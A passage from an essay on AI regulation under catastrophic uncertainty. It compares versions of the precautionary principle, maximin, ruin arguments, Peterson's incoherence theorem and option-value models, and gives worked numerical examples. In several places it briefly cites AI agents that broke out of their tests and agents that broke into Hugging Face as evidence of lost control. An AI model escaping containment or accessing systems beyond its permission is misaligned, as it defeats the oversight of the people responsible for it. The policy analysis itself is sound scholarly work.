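The formula has a more extreme problem. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with far more money. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But whatever tiny probability Pascal gives to the promise, the mugger can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss.

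The same thing happens in the formula when *L* becomes very large. Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk uses an estimate that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If extinction meant losing that many lives, a policy that killed a million people would be worthwhile under the formula if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 10 billion. Nobody could measure a reduction that small, so nobody could show that a proposed sacrifice was too large. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a 1% risk to billions of lives could seem to justify stopping AI development even without counting future people, which is why they think it so dangerous to rely on a figure without a sound method behind it.

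Tiny probabilities can also support opposite policies. Regulating AI has a minute chance of causing extinction, perhaps by delaying a system that would have deflected an asteroid, and so does failing to regulate it. If *L* is large enough, either chance outweighs all ordinary harms and benefits, and no one can say which chance is larger.

Most warnings about AI aren't Pascal's muggings, which rely on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. An American home has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of a reported fire in a given year, and insuring against that is reasonable. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is higher, though it covers the rest of the century. Someone could reject that figure as unfounded, but its size alone isn't a reason to dismiss it. The case for a particular rule may still come closer to a mugging, because it depends on how much the rule reduces the risk. If extinction has a probability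 of 1% and the rule removes a millionth of that, the chance that the rule prevents extinction is 1 in 100 million.

One of several limits philosophers have proposed is to cap the loss, for example by counting only people now alive. A rule that caused 1,000 deaths would then have to reduce the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 8 million to be justified. This avoids the most extreme conclusions, but it ignores future generations, as Bostrom's calculation of the best delay did.

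Another limit is to ignore any probability below some minimum. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, on the grounds that a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours and didn't worry about it. But people can divide a large risk into small ones. If each of 100 model releases has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a developer could ignore every one of them, even though the combined risk is about 0.5%. The minimum would have to apply to the whole series of releases, and someone would have to decide where the series begins and ends.

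A third proposal is to believe a claim less the more it promises. The mugger can easily add another zero to his offer, so we should find the larger offer less credible. This works well against muggers, and it is a reason for caution about claims involving trillions of future lives. It does less to weaken warnings about AI, because whoever issues the warning didn't invent the eight billion people now alive.

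The most practical limit for a government is to act only on a probability that some evidence supports, meaning evidence we would be less likely to see if the danger weren't real. The mugger offers no such evidence. Those who warn about AI can point to agents that broke out of a test, although people disagree about how strongly this supports a risk of extinction. The evidence doesn't have to make the danger likely. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years, or about a one-in-a-million chance per century. The US government has still paid astronomers since the 1990s to look for large asteroids, because craters show that such impacts happen and because looking costs little.

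## The precautionary principle and its versions

A government that can't reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe can look for a decision rule that doesn't require an estimate. The best known is the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules based on the idea that lack of certainty doesn't justify postponing protection against serious harm. West German officials developed it in the 1970s in response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea, and governments have since written versions of it into many environmental treaties.

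The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the two most famous versions. The first is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version. They wrote that people should take precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if scientists haven't fully established cause and effect, and that the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public," must bear the burden of proof.

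Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, went further before the US Senate in 2002. He wanted governments to prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence showed that it would not cause damage.

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts: the damage that triggers it, the state of knowledge it requires, and the remedy.

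| Version | Damage | State of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible | Short of full certainty | Don't cite the uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Causes not fully established | Take precautions, and make the proponent supply the proof |
| Blackwelder | Significant | Uncertain how bad or how likely | Stop the activity until evidence shows it is safe |

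The Rio version doesn't oblige anyone to pass a law. A legislator who accepts it can still vote against a testing rule because the tests would cost too much or wouldn't work, but can't vote against it merely because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous. The tobacco industry demanded certainty before precautions were taken, which counts against critics who call weak versions like this one trivial on the grounds that nobody makes that demand. At the other extreme, Blackwelder's version demands proof of harmlessness, and any such demand would amount to a ban on general-purpose AI.

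### Precautions with dangers of their own

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because precautions can cause harm too. Japan closed its reactors as a precaution after Fukushima, but the closure led to so many deaths in cold homes that the same principle would have called for keeping the reactors open.

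An AI model that finds weaknesses in software, for example, can help thieves or their targets. Under the Wingspread version, an agency would have to take precautions both against releasing it and against withholding it, which is impossible. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers, usually those of the new technology, and take for granted the ones they already live with.

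The objection is stronger the less harm it takes to trigger the principle. Almost any policy could harm someone, so the Wingspread version applies to almost any policy. If the principle covered only harms that could kill a million people, most side effects of precautions would not trigger it. Testing a model for a month before release costs money and may lead to some deaths, but it is hard to describe how it would kill a million people.

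This reply is less complete for AI than for a pesticide, because both sides describe catastrophes. Opponents of a halt warn that an authoritarian state might build the technology first, or that a pandemic might strike before AI can help stop it. A version of the principle for AI therefore has to hold stories about the dangers of restricting AI to the same standard as stories about the dangers of permitting it.

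### Maximin and minimax regret

Several philosophers have turned the principle into *maximin*, the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must permit or restrict some kind of AI, and that the losses, in arbitrary units, are as follows:

| | Danger is real | Danger isn't real |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | −1,000 | 0 |
| Restrict | −20 | −20 |

The worst outcome of permitting is −1,000 and the worst outcome of restricting is −20, so a government that follows maximin restricts, even if the probability that the danger is real is one in a billion. A government that maximizes expected value restricts only if that probability exceeds 2%, since 2% of 1,000 is 20. At a probability of 1%, it permits, because permitting loses 10 on average and restricting loses 20 for certain.

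Maximin is not a sensible rule for all decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and one worth either 15 or 5. Under maximin you would have to take the first, even if you were 99% sure that the second would be worth 15.

Another weakness, which matters more for AI, is that the table assumes the restriction works. If it might fail, the government could pay for it and still suffer the disaster. The worst outcome of restricting is then −1,020, compared with −1,000 for permitting, so maximin requires the government to permit. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a similar case, in which a lake is dying and adding iron acetate might save it. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water, and one group of scientists thinks the lake will die regardless. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because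 the worst possible result of adding the chemical is a dead lake and sick animals. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice.

No AI law is sure to work, so maximin in this strict form counts against nearly all of them. This is a problem for Tokson, who rests his case for AI regulation on maximin. He writes that regulation is justified, and better than waiting, if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. But a rule that only makes a catastrophe less likely improves the expected value and leaves the worst outcome unchanged, so expected value is a better foundation for his conclusion. He also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the innovation it prevented would probably do more good than AI would do harm, which a strict follower of maximin can't concede.

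Suppose instead that the restriction works against the original danger but might cause a disaster of its own, perhaps by leaving the technology to a less careful country. Permitting the technology would then have lost nothing.

| | Danger is real | Danger isn't real | Restricting causes disaster | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 | 980 |
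| Restrict | −20 | −20 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Maximin now gives a tie, which a related rule, *minimax regret*, breaks. The regret of an outcome is the difference between it and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances. If the danger is real, a government that permits loses 1,000 when it could have lost 20, so its regret is 980. If restricting causes the disaster, a government that restricts loses 1,000 when it could have lost nothing, so its regret is 1,000. The rule selects the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is permitting.

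That result deserves little weight. If the disaster caused by restricting were 970, both rules would favour restricting. A 3% change in a number that nobody can measure can therefore reverse the advice, while the likelihood of each disaster has no effect on it. Suppose the original danger has a probability of 5% and restricting has a 1% chance of causing disaster. Permitting then loses 50 on average and restricting loses about 30. If the two probabilities are swapped, permitting loses 10 and restricting loses 69. Even a rough idea of which disaster is more likely is more useful here than either rule.

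Some economists prefer minimax regret to maximin as a version of the precautionary principle, because it gives some weight to the benefits lost by taking a precaution. They also favour measures that would do good even if the danger did not exist, such as making hospitals resilient to cyberattacks.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin in 2006, but only for decisions that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

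- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

His everyday example is a family that pays a small premium to insure its house against a loss it couldn't bear.

AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities, since there is no accepted method for choosing among the published estimates of extinction risk. Anyone who trusts one of the estimates doesn't need maximin. At the 10% Tokson relies on, a government using the expected values in the first table would restrict AI anyway. Human extinction is clearly unacceptable, but people disagree about whether it is realistic. Agents that break out of their tests are at least some evidence that developers can lose control of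 their systems.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. If advanced AI could prevent even a small share of deaths from disease, most people would care a great deal. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition as allowing large gains, as long as they are of a kind that could never make up for the disaster. Profits and convenience plausibly fit that description, since nobody would weigh them against the survival of humanity. It is less plausible for lives saved by medicine, because lives are also what we would lose in the disaster.

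How much is lost depends on the restriction, from almost nothing for a duty to report incidents to a great deal for a ban on the most capable models.

The cautious option must also guarantee something, as the insurer guarantees the family a payment if the house burns down. A reporting duty doesn't guarantee that there will be no catastrophe. A worldwide ban that everyone obeyed would come closest to a guarantee, but it would sacrifice a great deal, and a ban in a single country might sacrifice a great deal while guaranteeing almost nothing. A limit on a narrow class of the most capable models, enforced in every country able to build them, would come nearest to meeting Gardiner's conditions, but no such limit exists. Governments can still defend reporting and testing duties, but only by weighing costs against benefits.

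### Matching the remedy to the evidence

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to avoid paralysis without relying on maximin. He agrees with the Rio Declaration that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, but he also requires the remedy to be in proportion to the damage and to what is known about it. For him, proportion requires *consistency*, which means that the same version of the principle must not recommend both for and against a precaution. It also requires *efficiency*, which means that the government should choose the cheapest of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

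To apply the method, a government sets a safety target, such as no AI accident that kills more than a million people. It then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that leads to consistent recommendations. Suppose it first requires only that somebody can describe how the accident might happen. That standard would support a ban on training larger models, but it would also count against the ban, because somebody can describe how a ban might drive the work into secret military projects and lead to an even worse accident.

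The government therefore raises the standard and considers only dangers supported by experimental or historical evidence. If it finds evidence that agents escape from their tests, but none that a ban would lead to secret projects, the advice becomes consistent. If strict containment would meet the target as well as a ban, the government should require containment because it is cheaper.

The method makes people apply one standard to both sides, which is an improvement on the Wingspread version. It also discourages campaigners from choosing a standard that only their evidence can meet, because the government has to use the lowest one that works. But somebody still has to choose the target, and targets of no more than a thousand deaths and no more than a million may lead to different advice. If the evidence for the two dangers is equally good, no standard will separate them, so the method gives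 no answer.

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein proposed his own repair, an *anti-catastrophe principle*. He thinks that when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to it, it may make sense for regulators to identify the worst cases and prevent the worst of them. He would still have them choose the least costly effective measure, count the dangers it creates, and consider who bears the burden. This is a large concession from the precautionary principle's best-known critic, and it brings him close to Gardiner. But like Gardiner's version, his principle is little help when permitting and restricting could each lead to a catastrophe.

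### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would apply the precautionary principle only to risks of *ruin*, meaning harm that is irreversible and can spread through an entire connected system. Ruin is like a gambler losing all his money, which leaves him nothing to win it back with. For other risks, they recommend ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. They therefore exempt small-scale nuclear power, because the harm from an accident stays fairly local, but not genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and can't be recalled.

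One argument for precaution is that small risks of ruin add up, including those from successive AI model releases. Someone who accepts a risk because it is a one-off has the same reason to accept the next one, and if the risks stay the same size, ruin eventually becomes almost certain. But if the first model carried a 1% risk and each later model carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 2%, no matter how many models were released. So the argument counts against developers who keep taking the same risk, but not against those who reduce it fast enough.

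Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts for ever, so the harm is infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh it. But then a 10% chance of ruin is no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance, because the expected harm is infinite in both cases. If restricting AI has any chance of leading to extinction, restricting it is as bad as leaving it unrestricted, and the argument leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, since life has survived natural variations for three billion years. That reply doesn't cover new political dangers, such as an arms race between states that have each restricted civilian AI. Humanity would not have lasted for ever anyway, so the harm is better described as enormous than as infinite.

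Taleb and colleagues argue that distrust of scientific models calls for more caution, although people who distrust the models often conclude that we shouldn't act on them. Suppose a new technology will bring an average benefit of 10, and any result below −20 means ruin. If the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the chance of ruin is about 0.1%. If we are less sure and the standard deviation is 20, the chance is about 7%, even though the average benefit is the same. By this reasoning, somebody who thinks nobody can predict what AI will do should be more worried than somebody who trusts an optimistic forecast.

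However, the calculation assumes that ruin is possible, which many sceptics about AI extinction deny. Genetically modified crops show why this assumption matters. By 2014 they made up almost 90% of American maize, and in 2016 a review by the US National Academies found no evidence that food from them was less safe than other food. Taleb and colleagues could fairly answer that a short safety record proves little about ruin. But they could say the same of anything new that spreads, so the answer doesn't help a government decide which new things to stop.

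Their distinction between local and spreading harm is still useful for AI. A model that anyone can download and copy spreads more easily than any crop, whereas a hospital's tumour detector stays in the hospital. A government concerned only with ruin could leave most uses of AI unregulated.

### Peterson's theorem

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that no version of the principle can serve as a rule for choosing between options. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the theorem before attacking it. Peterson proved that nobody can consistently accept all of the following conditions, in which "fatal" means bad enough to trigger the principle:

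- *Precaution*: if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to do so, prefer the other.
- *Archimedes*: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- *Dominance*: don't prefer one option to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
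- *Total order*: rank all the options, and if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C.

Roughly speaking, the problem comes from the first two conditions. Suppose one AI system would cure more people than another but is more likely to cause a disaster. The Archimedean condition implies that the two systems are equally good at some difference in risk. If that difference is large enough to matter under the precaution condition, the safer system must be better, which contradicts their being equally good.

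Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson assumes we can list the possible outcomes, when precaution matters most in cases where we can't. When companies began selling CFCs, for example, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer as a concern. Boyer-Kassem also objects that the Archimedean condition directly contradicts many supporters of precaution, who believe that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe, so it is no surprise that the condition conflicts with the precautionary principle.

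His last objection is that Peterson's precaution condition considers only the most likely way each option could go wrong. Suppose a team can repair a leaking reactor by either of two methods. The first kills the team if a valve bursts, which has a 5% chance of happening. The second kills them if any of ten devices explodes, each with a separate 2% chance, or about 20% in total. Under Peterson's condition, the team should compare 5% with 2% and choose the second method, which no sensible advocate of precaution would recommend because it is about four times as likely to kill them.

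Peterson (2017) replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer all of these objections, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* that he had not answered them. A later article, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, generalises Peterson's assumptions so that they no longer require people to be able to compare every pair of likelihoods.

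The reactor example is a good reason to reject Peterson's wording, but the conflict over trade-offs would remain even with better wording. Anyone who holds that no benefit can justify a risk of extinction has to reject the Archimedean condition. They must then oppose any AI system that noticeably raises that risk, however many lives it would save. The theorem does not apply to the Rio version because that version only rules out lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay and does not rank the options.

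### One release or all of them

Even a coherent version of the principle can give different answers depending on whether it is applied to each model release or to all releases together. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out in a reply to *AI Survival Stories* that each release may carry too little risk to trigger the principle while all of them together carry enough. The proposal to ignore tiny probabilities has the same problem. The releases should probably go ahead if judged separately, since each brings benefits, but not if judged together, and the principle doesn't specify which way to judge them. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the narrow view, as they have with climate change.

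Vredenburgh adds that some dangers build up across a whole system without showing in any part of it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were few failures to alarm regulators until the whole system had become fragile. If armies, banks and hospitals all come to depend on connected AI systems, each new connection may look harmless. Central banks now run stress tests to see how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and she wants researchers to develop something similar for AI.

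The choice of scope is a serious problem for an agency that approves models one at a time. It is less serious for a legislature, because a law covers every release made while it is in force, so the relevant risk is their combined risk. Legislators still have to decide how many years to look ahead.

### The innovation principle

European industry has responded to the precautionary principle by proposing an *innovation principle*, under which officials would have to fully assess how any proposed rule would affect innovation. Since 2013 a group of large companies has urged the EU to adopt it. Some critics regard it as an attempt by lobbyists to neutralise precaution.

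The two principles conflict in their strong forms. Someone who thinks no benefit can justify a risk of disaster can't agree with someone who thinks speculative fears should never delay a product. In their weak forms, both principles require officials to compare the consequences of a false alarm with those of a missed danger, and officials can use a single calculation for both.

Suppose an agency gives each AI model a test that produces a danger score. Harmless models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 1, but the scores in each group vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap heavily. The agency restricts every model that scores above some cutoff. With the losses from the first table, a false alarm costs 20 and a missed danger costs 980. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, the cutoff with the lowest expected loss is

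0.5 + ln(20/980) + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]

| Share of models that are dangerous | Cutoff | Harmless models restricted | Dangerous models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.8 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 2% | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 10% | −1.2 | 88% | 99% |
| 50% | −3.4 | Almost all | Almost all |

Whatever the test shows, the agency should permit nearly everything if dangerous models are very rare, as supporters of the innovation principle would like, and restrict nearly everything if they are common, as supporters of precaution would like. The test result makes much difference only between these extremes. If the test is completely uninformative, the agency should permit everything when the danger is below 2% and restrict everything when it is above. Two people who put the danger at 1.9% and 2.1% would then want opposite policies, which may be part of why the argument about AI is so polarised.

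The calculation requires officials to work out how bad each kind of mistake would be. They can do that for an AI system with a particular job, such as approving loans, especially if they first let a company try it on a few customers under supervision. They can't do it for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything people will use it for.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, sees this as a reason to give up on general rules. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the risk categories in the EU's AI Act to the precautionary principle, which has been in the EU's treaties since 1992. It argues that such frameworks suit older kinds of AI but not generative models like ChatGPT, and that regulators should deal with applications case by case. This approach is reasonable for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because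 medical regulators already know what bad advice does to patients. It works less well for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they weren't part of any application and no regulator of hospitals or banks would have been responsible for them.

### A duty under international law

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments are already legally obliged to follow the precautionary principle, rather than free to follow or ignore it. It says that precaution has become a general principle of international law and now extends to any threat to humanity's existence whose likelihood is uncertain. Human rights law also requires states to take active steps to protect life. The paper concludes that states have a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

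The claim about human rights has some official support. In 2018 the UN committee that oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights advised states to pay due regard to the precautionary approach when they protect life from environmental damage. This advice extends fairly naturally from pollution to AI. But it isn't binding, and China, which has some of the leading AI developers, has signed the covenant without ratifying it.

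The claim about general international law is weaker. The Rio Declaration isn't a treaty. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges declined to decide whether precaution had become a general principle of law. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend in that direction. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content.

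A court that accepted the whole argument would still have to say what states must do. If it used the Rio version, states would have to take only cost-effective measures, according to their capabilities. A government that did nothing but require developers to report serious incidents could claim to have complied.

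## When waiting to learn is worth its price

A government that delays an AI law until it knows more may avoid imposing a needless rule, but it leaves people exposed to the danger in the meantime. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly in relation to wild land and pollution.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how to decide whether to develop wild land when nobody can restore it afterwards and people will later know better what it was worth. If one course of action can't be undone and more information is coming, the course that can still be changed is worth more than a simple comparison of averages suggests, and the difference is called its *option value*. The French economist Claude Henry published the same basic result in the same year.

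Suppose a company could dam a wild valley. The dam would earn 10 in its first year and 100 over the rest of its life. If nobody builds it, the valley is equally likely to turn out to be worth 180 or nothing to later visitors, which averages 90. Building now brings 110, building next year brings 100, and never building brings 90, so the company should build now.

Now suppose that a survey will reveal the valley's value within a year. If the company waits, it can leave the valley alone if the valley is worth 180 and build the dam if it is worth nothing, which brings 140 on average. The survey alone makes waiting better than building. The option value is 40, the difference between 140 and the 100 that waiting would bring without the survey. The survey itself is worth 30, because it raises the best available result from 110 to 140. *Information and the concept of option value* examines how the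 two values are related.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, stresses that the case for waiting requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Without the survey, the company would lose 10 by waiting and gain nothing. If it could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it should build at once, collect the first year's 10 and decide again after the survey.

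### Two things that may be impossible to undo

With the valley, only building is irreversible. With AI, both the harm and the rule may be.

Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, and the release of a model that anyone can copy is a more common one. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the milder example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw once adopted, even if it becomes clear that pupils are learning less. If harms like these can't be undone, option value favours restricting AI now and relaxing the restriction later.

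But the effects of a policy can be irreversible too. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that a country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the pollution does little damage can't quickly get its money back. An AI law could also have lasting effects. If a legislature passes a licensing law in 2027 and repeals it in 2031, the repeal won't revive companies that closed or bring back researchers who moved abroad. The repeal may also fail to pass, because the agency's staff and the companies that already have licences will have reasons to oppose it. Option value favours waiting if the rule is the irreversible choice.

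Both sides can therefore argue for keeping options open. To choose between them, a government needs some idea of how likely each irreversible result is and how bad it would be.

### A worked example

Suppose a danger from AI is real with probability 10%, and the disaster would cost 1,000. In a few years everyone will know whether the danger is real. If it is real and the government hasn't acted, the disaster happens before then with probability *q*. A rule adopted now costs 10 and prevents the disaster. If the danger turns out not to be real, the government tries to repeal the rule. The repeal fails with probability *r*, in which case the rule costs another 40.

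A government that waits has an expected loss of 0.1 × *q* × 1,000, or 100*q*. One that acts now pays 10 and has a 90% chance of finding the rule needless, so its expected loss is 10 + 0.9 × *r* × 40, or 10 + 36*r*. Acting now is better when

*q* > (10 + 36*r*)/100

| Chance that a needless rule can't be repealed (*r*) | Expected cost of acting now | Acting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
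| 0 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 28 | 28% |
| 100% | 46 | 46% |

If *r* is 50% and *q* is 20%, waiting loses 20 on average and acting loses 28, so the government should wait. If *q* is 40%, waiting loses 40 and the government should act. Someone who compared only a permanent rule, which loses 50 in total, with never having one, which loses 100 on average, would adopt the rule whatever *q* was.

Now suppose the government will learn nothing. If it waits and no disaster happens, its estimate of the danger barely changes. (If *q* is 20%, the estimate falls from 10% to about 8%.) The danger still outweighs the cost of 40, so a government that waited adopts the rule, and one that acted at once keeps it. Both bear the cost of 40, so it is no longer a reason to wait, and the threshold is about 10% for every value of *r*. The 36*r* in the formula is therefore the option value of waiting, which disappears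 if no information is coming or if the rule is easy to repeal.

*q* depends on whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the disaster. If a danger comes from systems that nobody will build for ten years, and researchers will understand it in three, *q* is close to zero and waiting adds little risk. If the disaster itself would be the first proof that it could happen, *q* is 100%, and the government should act even if it can never repeal the rule.

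The example leaves out what the rule costs in later years if the danger is real. If that is also 40, the thresholds rise slightly, to 10%, 29% and 48%. The example also assumes that a government that waits will learn the truth for certain. In practice, it may get another inconclusive test, which makes waiting less attractive. The most important assumption is that the rule works perfectly. If it prevents only one disaster in five, acting early saves 20*q* instead of 100*q*. Even a rule that is easy to repeal is then worth adopting early only if *q* is above 50%, and a rule with an even chance of becoming permanent isn't worth adopting early at any value of *q*.

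### How often governments undo their rules

Few AI laws are old enough to provide evidence about *r*, but older research on government agencies gives some idea of it. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis challenged this finding in 2002 because Kaufman's method missed any agency that was both created and abolished between those years. Lewis found that about three in five of the agencies the United States had created since 1946 were gone by 1997. Both studies counted agencies rather than rules, and a new agency often takes over an old one's rules, so the figure for rules could be higher or lower.

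Repeal seems to depend heavily on who holds power. Since 1996, Congress has been able to overturn a new agency rule by simple majorities if the president agrees. It overturned one rule this way in the first twenty years, then 16 in 2017 and 2018, after one party had won the presidency and both houses of Congress. All but one of those 16 rules were only months old, and the votes had more to do with the change of government than with any discovery that the rules were unnecessary.

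How easily a rule can be reversed also depends on its form. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. A president can't repeal a statute that way. European legislators have postponed parts of a statute, but they needed a new law to do it.

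A low *r* also has a drawback, because officials who can easily drop a needless rule can also drop one that guards against a real danger. The example leaves out this possibility by assuming that everyone will agree on the truth.

Governments may also be slow to tighten a law that proves too weak, so a lenient policy can be as hard to change as a strict one. Congress did not strengthen the drug law of 1938 until 1962, after the thalidomide scandal. A 1996 law protects American websites from most liability for what users post. In the following 25 years Congress narrowed it substantially only once, in 2018, to deal with sex trafficking. By then some of the largest companies in the world relied on it.

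### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described this as a general problem with new technologies and called it the "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012).

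Leaded petrol shows how a technology can become harder to regulate while evidence of its harm accumulates. American companies began selling it in 1923, when a ban would have inconvenienced few people. By the 1970s, the evidence of harm was much stronger, but car engines and refineries had been designed around leaded petrol for decades, and the United States took about twenty years to remove it from cars. Yet the harm was partly foreseeable. Public health experts warned the government about lead in 1925, and it let sales continue. This dilemma can therefore become an excuse for ignoring early evidence.

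The worked example assumes that a government that waits and learns that the danger is real can always adopt the rule in time. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that it may not be able to. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, by the time the government learns this, hospitals, banks and armies depend too heavily on the dangerous systems for it to adopt the rule before disaster strikes. If *q* is 10% and the danger is real, the chance that waiting ends in disaster is 10% + (90% × 20%), or 28%. That equals the threshold when *r* is 50%, so waiting, which was clearly better without the added risk, is now only as good as adopting the rule immediately.

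Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily reverse and correct, since he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. For AI, his advice favours releasing a model through a company's own servers, where the company can withdraw it, over publishing the weights. It also favours rules that a legislature can adjust without rebuilding an agency. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies similar reasoning to AI that could transform society, and concludes that governments should now build the capacity to act.

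Flexibility has drawbacks, however. A developer may not spend five years and a billion dollars on secure data centres if it expects that the rule requiring them will be gone in two. And preferring the reversible option doesn't help when both options are hard to undo.

### Whether expecting to learn favours caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting to learn more about a danger should make us more careful now only under restrictive conditions. Arrow and Fisher's result might suggest a more general rule.

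In Gollier and colleagues' model, people use a possibly toxic substance over two periods. Some of what they use in the first period remains in the second, and the damage in the second period depends on the total. Before the second period, scientists report on how toxic the substance is. The question is whether people should use less of it in the first period if they expect a more informative report.

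Expecting a better report has two opposite effects on how cautious people are now. They will be able to match their later use to the real danger, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back today. But their later use will also depend more on the news, which makes their future less certain, and people often respond to uncertainty by giving something up now, as they do when they save money. Economists call the strength of this second response *prudence*. If *v* is the value people place on what they consume, prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″, and aversion to risk is −*v*″/*v*′. Gollier and colleagues find that better information favours early caution only if prudence is more than twice the aversion to risk. This condition is also sufficient for small risks and for dangers that can take only two levels.

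Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a single number, *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. At 1, a 10% rise in income is worth the same to a poor person and a rich one, and above 1 it is worth more to the poor person. Under this description, prudence is more than twice the aversion to risk only if the number is below 1. According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates of the number range from 0.1 to 100.

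They then add irreversibility by assuming that people can't remove the substance faster than it decays. In a numerical example with relative risk aversion of 0.5, the most informative report cuts first-period use from 10 to 4 if the accumulated substance can be removed, and to less than 2 if it can't. When relative risk aversion is 2, the two effects work against each other, and better information can lead people to use either more or less. The result also changes if the precaution is irreversible instead. In Kolstad's model, where a country must keep controlling pollution at least as strictly as before, the prospect of learning is a reason to delay.

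The model fits harms that build up with use, such as people's growing dependence on AI, better than a single disaster. Still, it refutes the claim that scientific uncertainty alone always justifies acting early. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle*, a later summary, also lists ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambling when the odds are unknown, among the economic arguments for precaution. It warns that people can misuse the precautionary principle for protectionism.

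### Slow adoption of a fast technology

Acemoglu and Lensman apply the idea of irreversible harm to a technology like AI, which can spread to every industry. Using it makes an industry's output grow faster, but the technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries won't be able to give it up, and the damage they suffer will be proportional to how powerful it has become. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so industries should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm.

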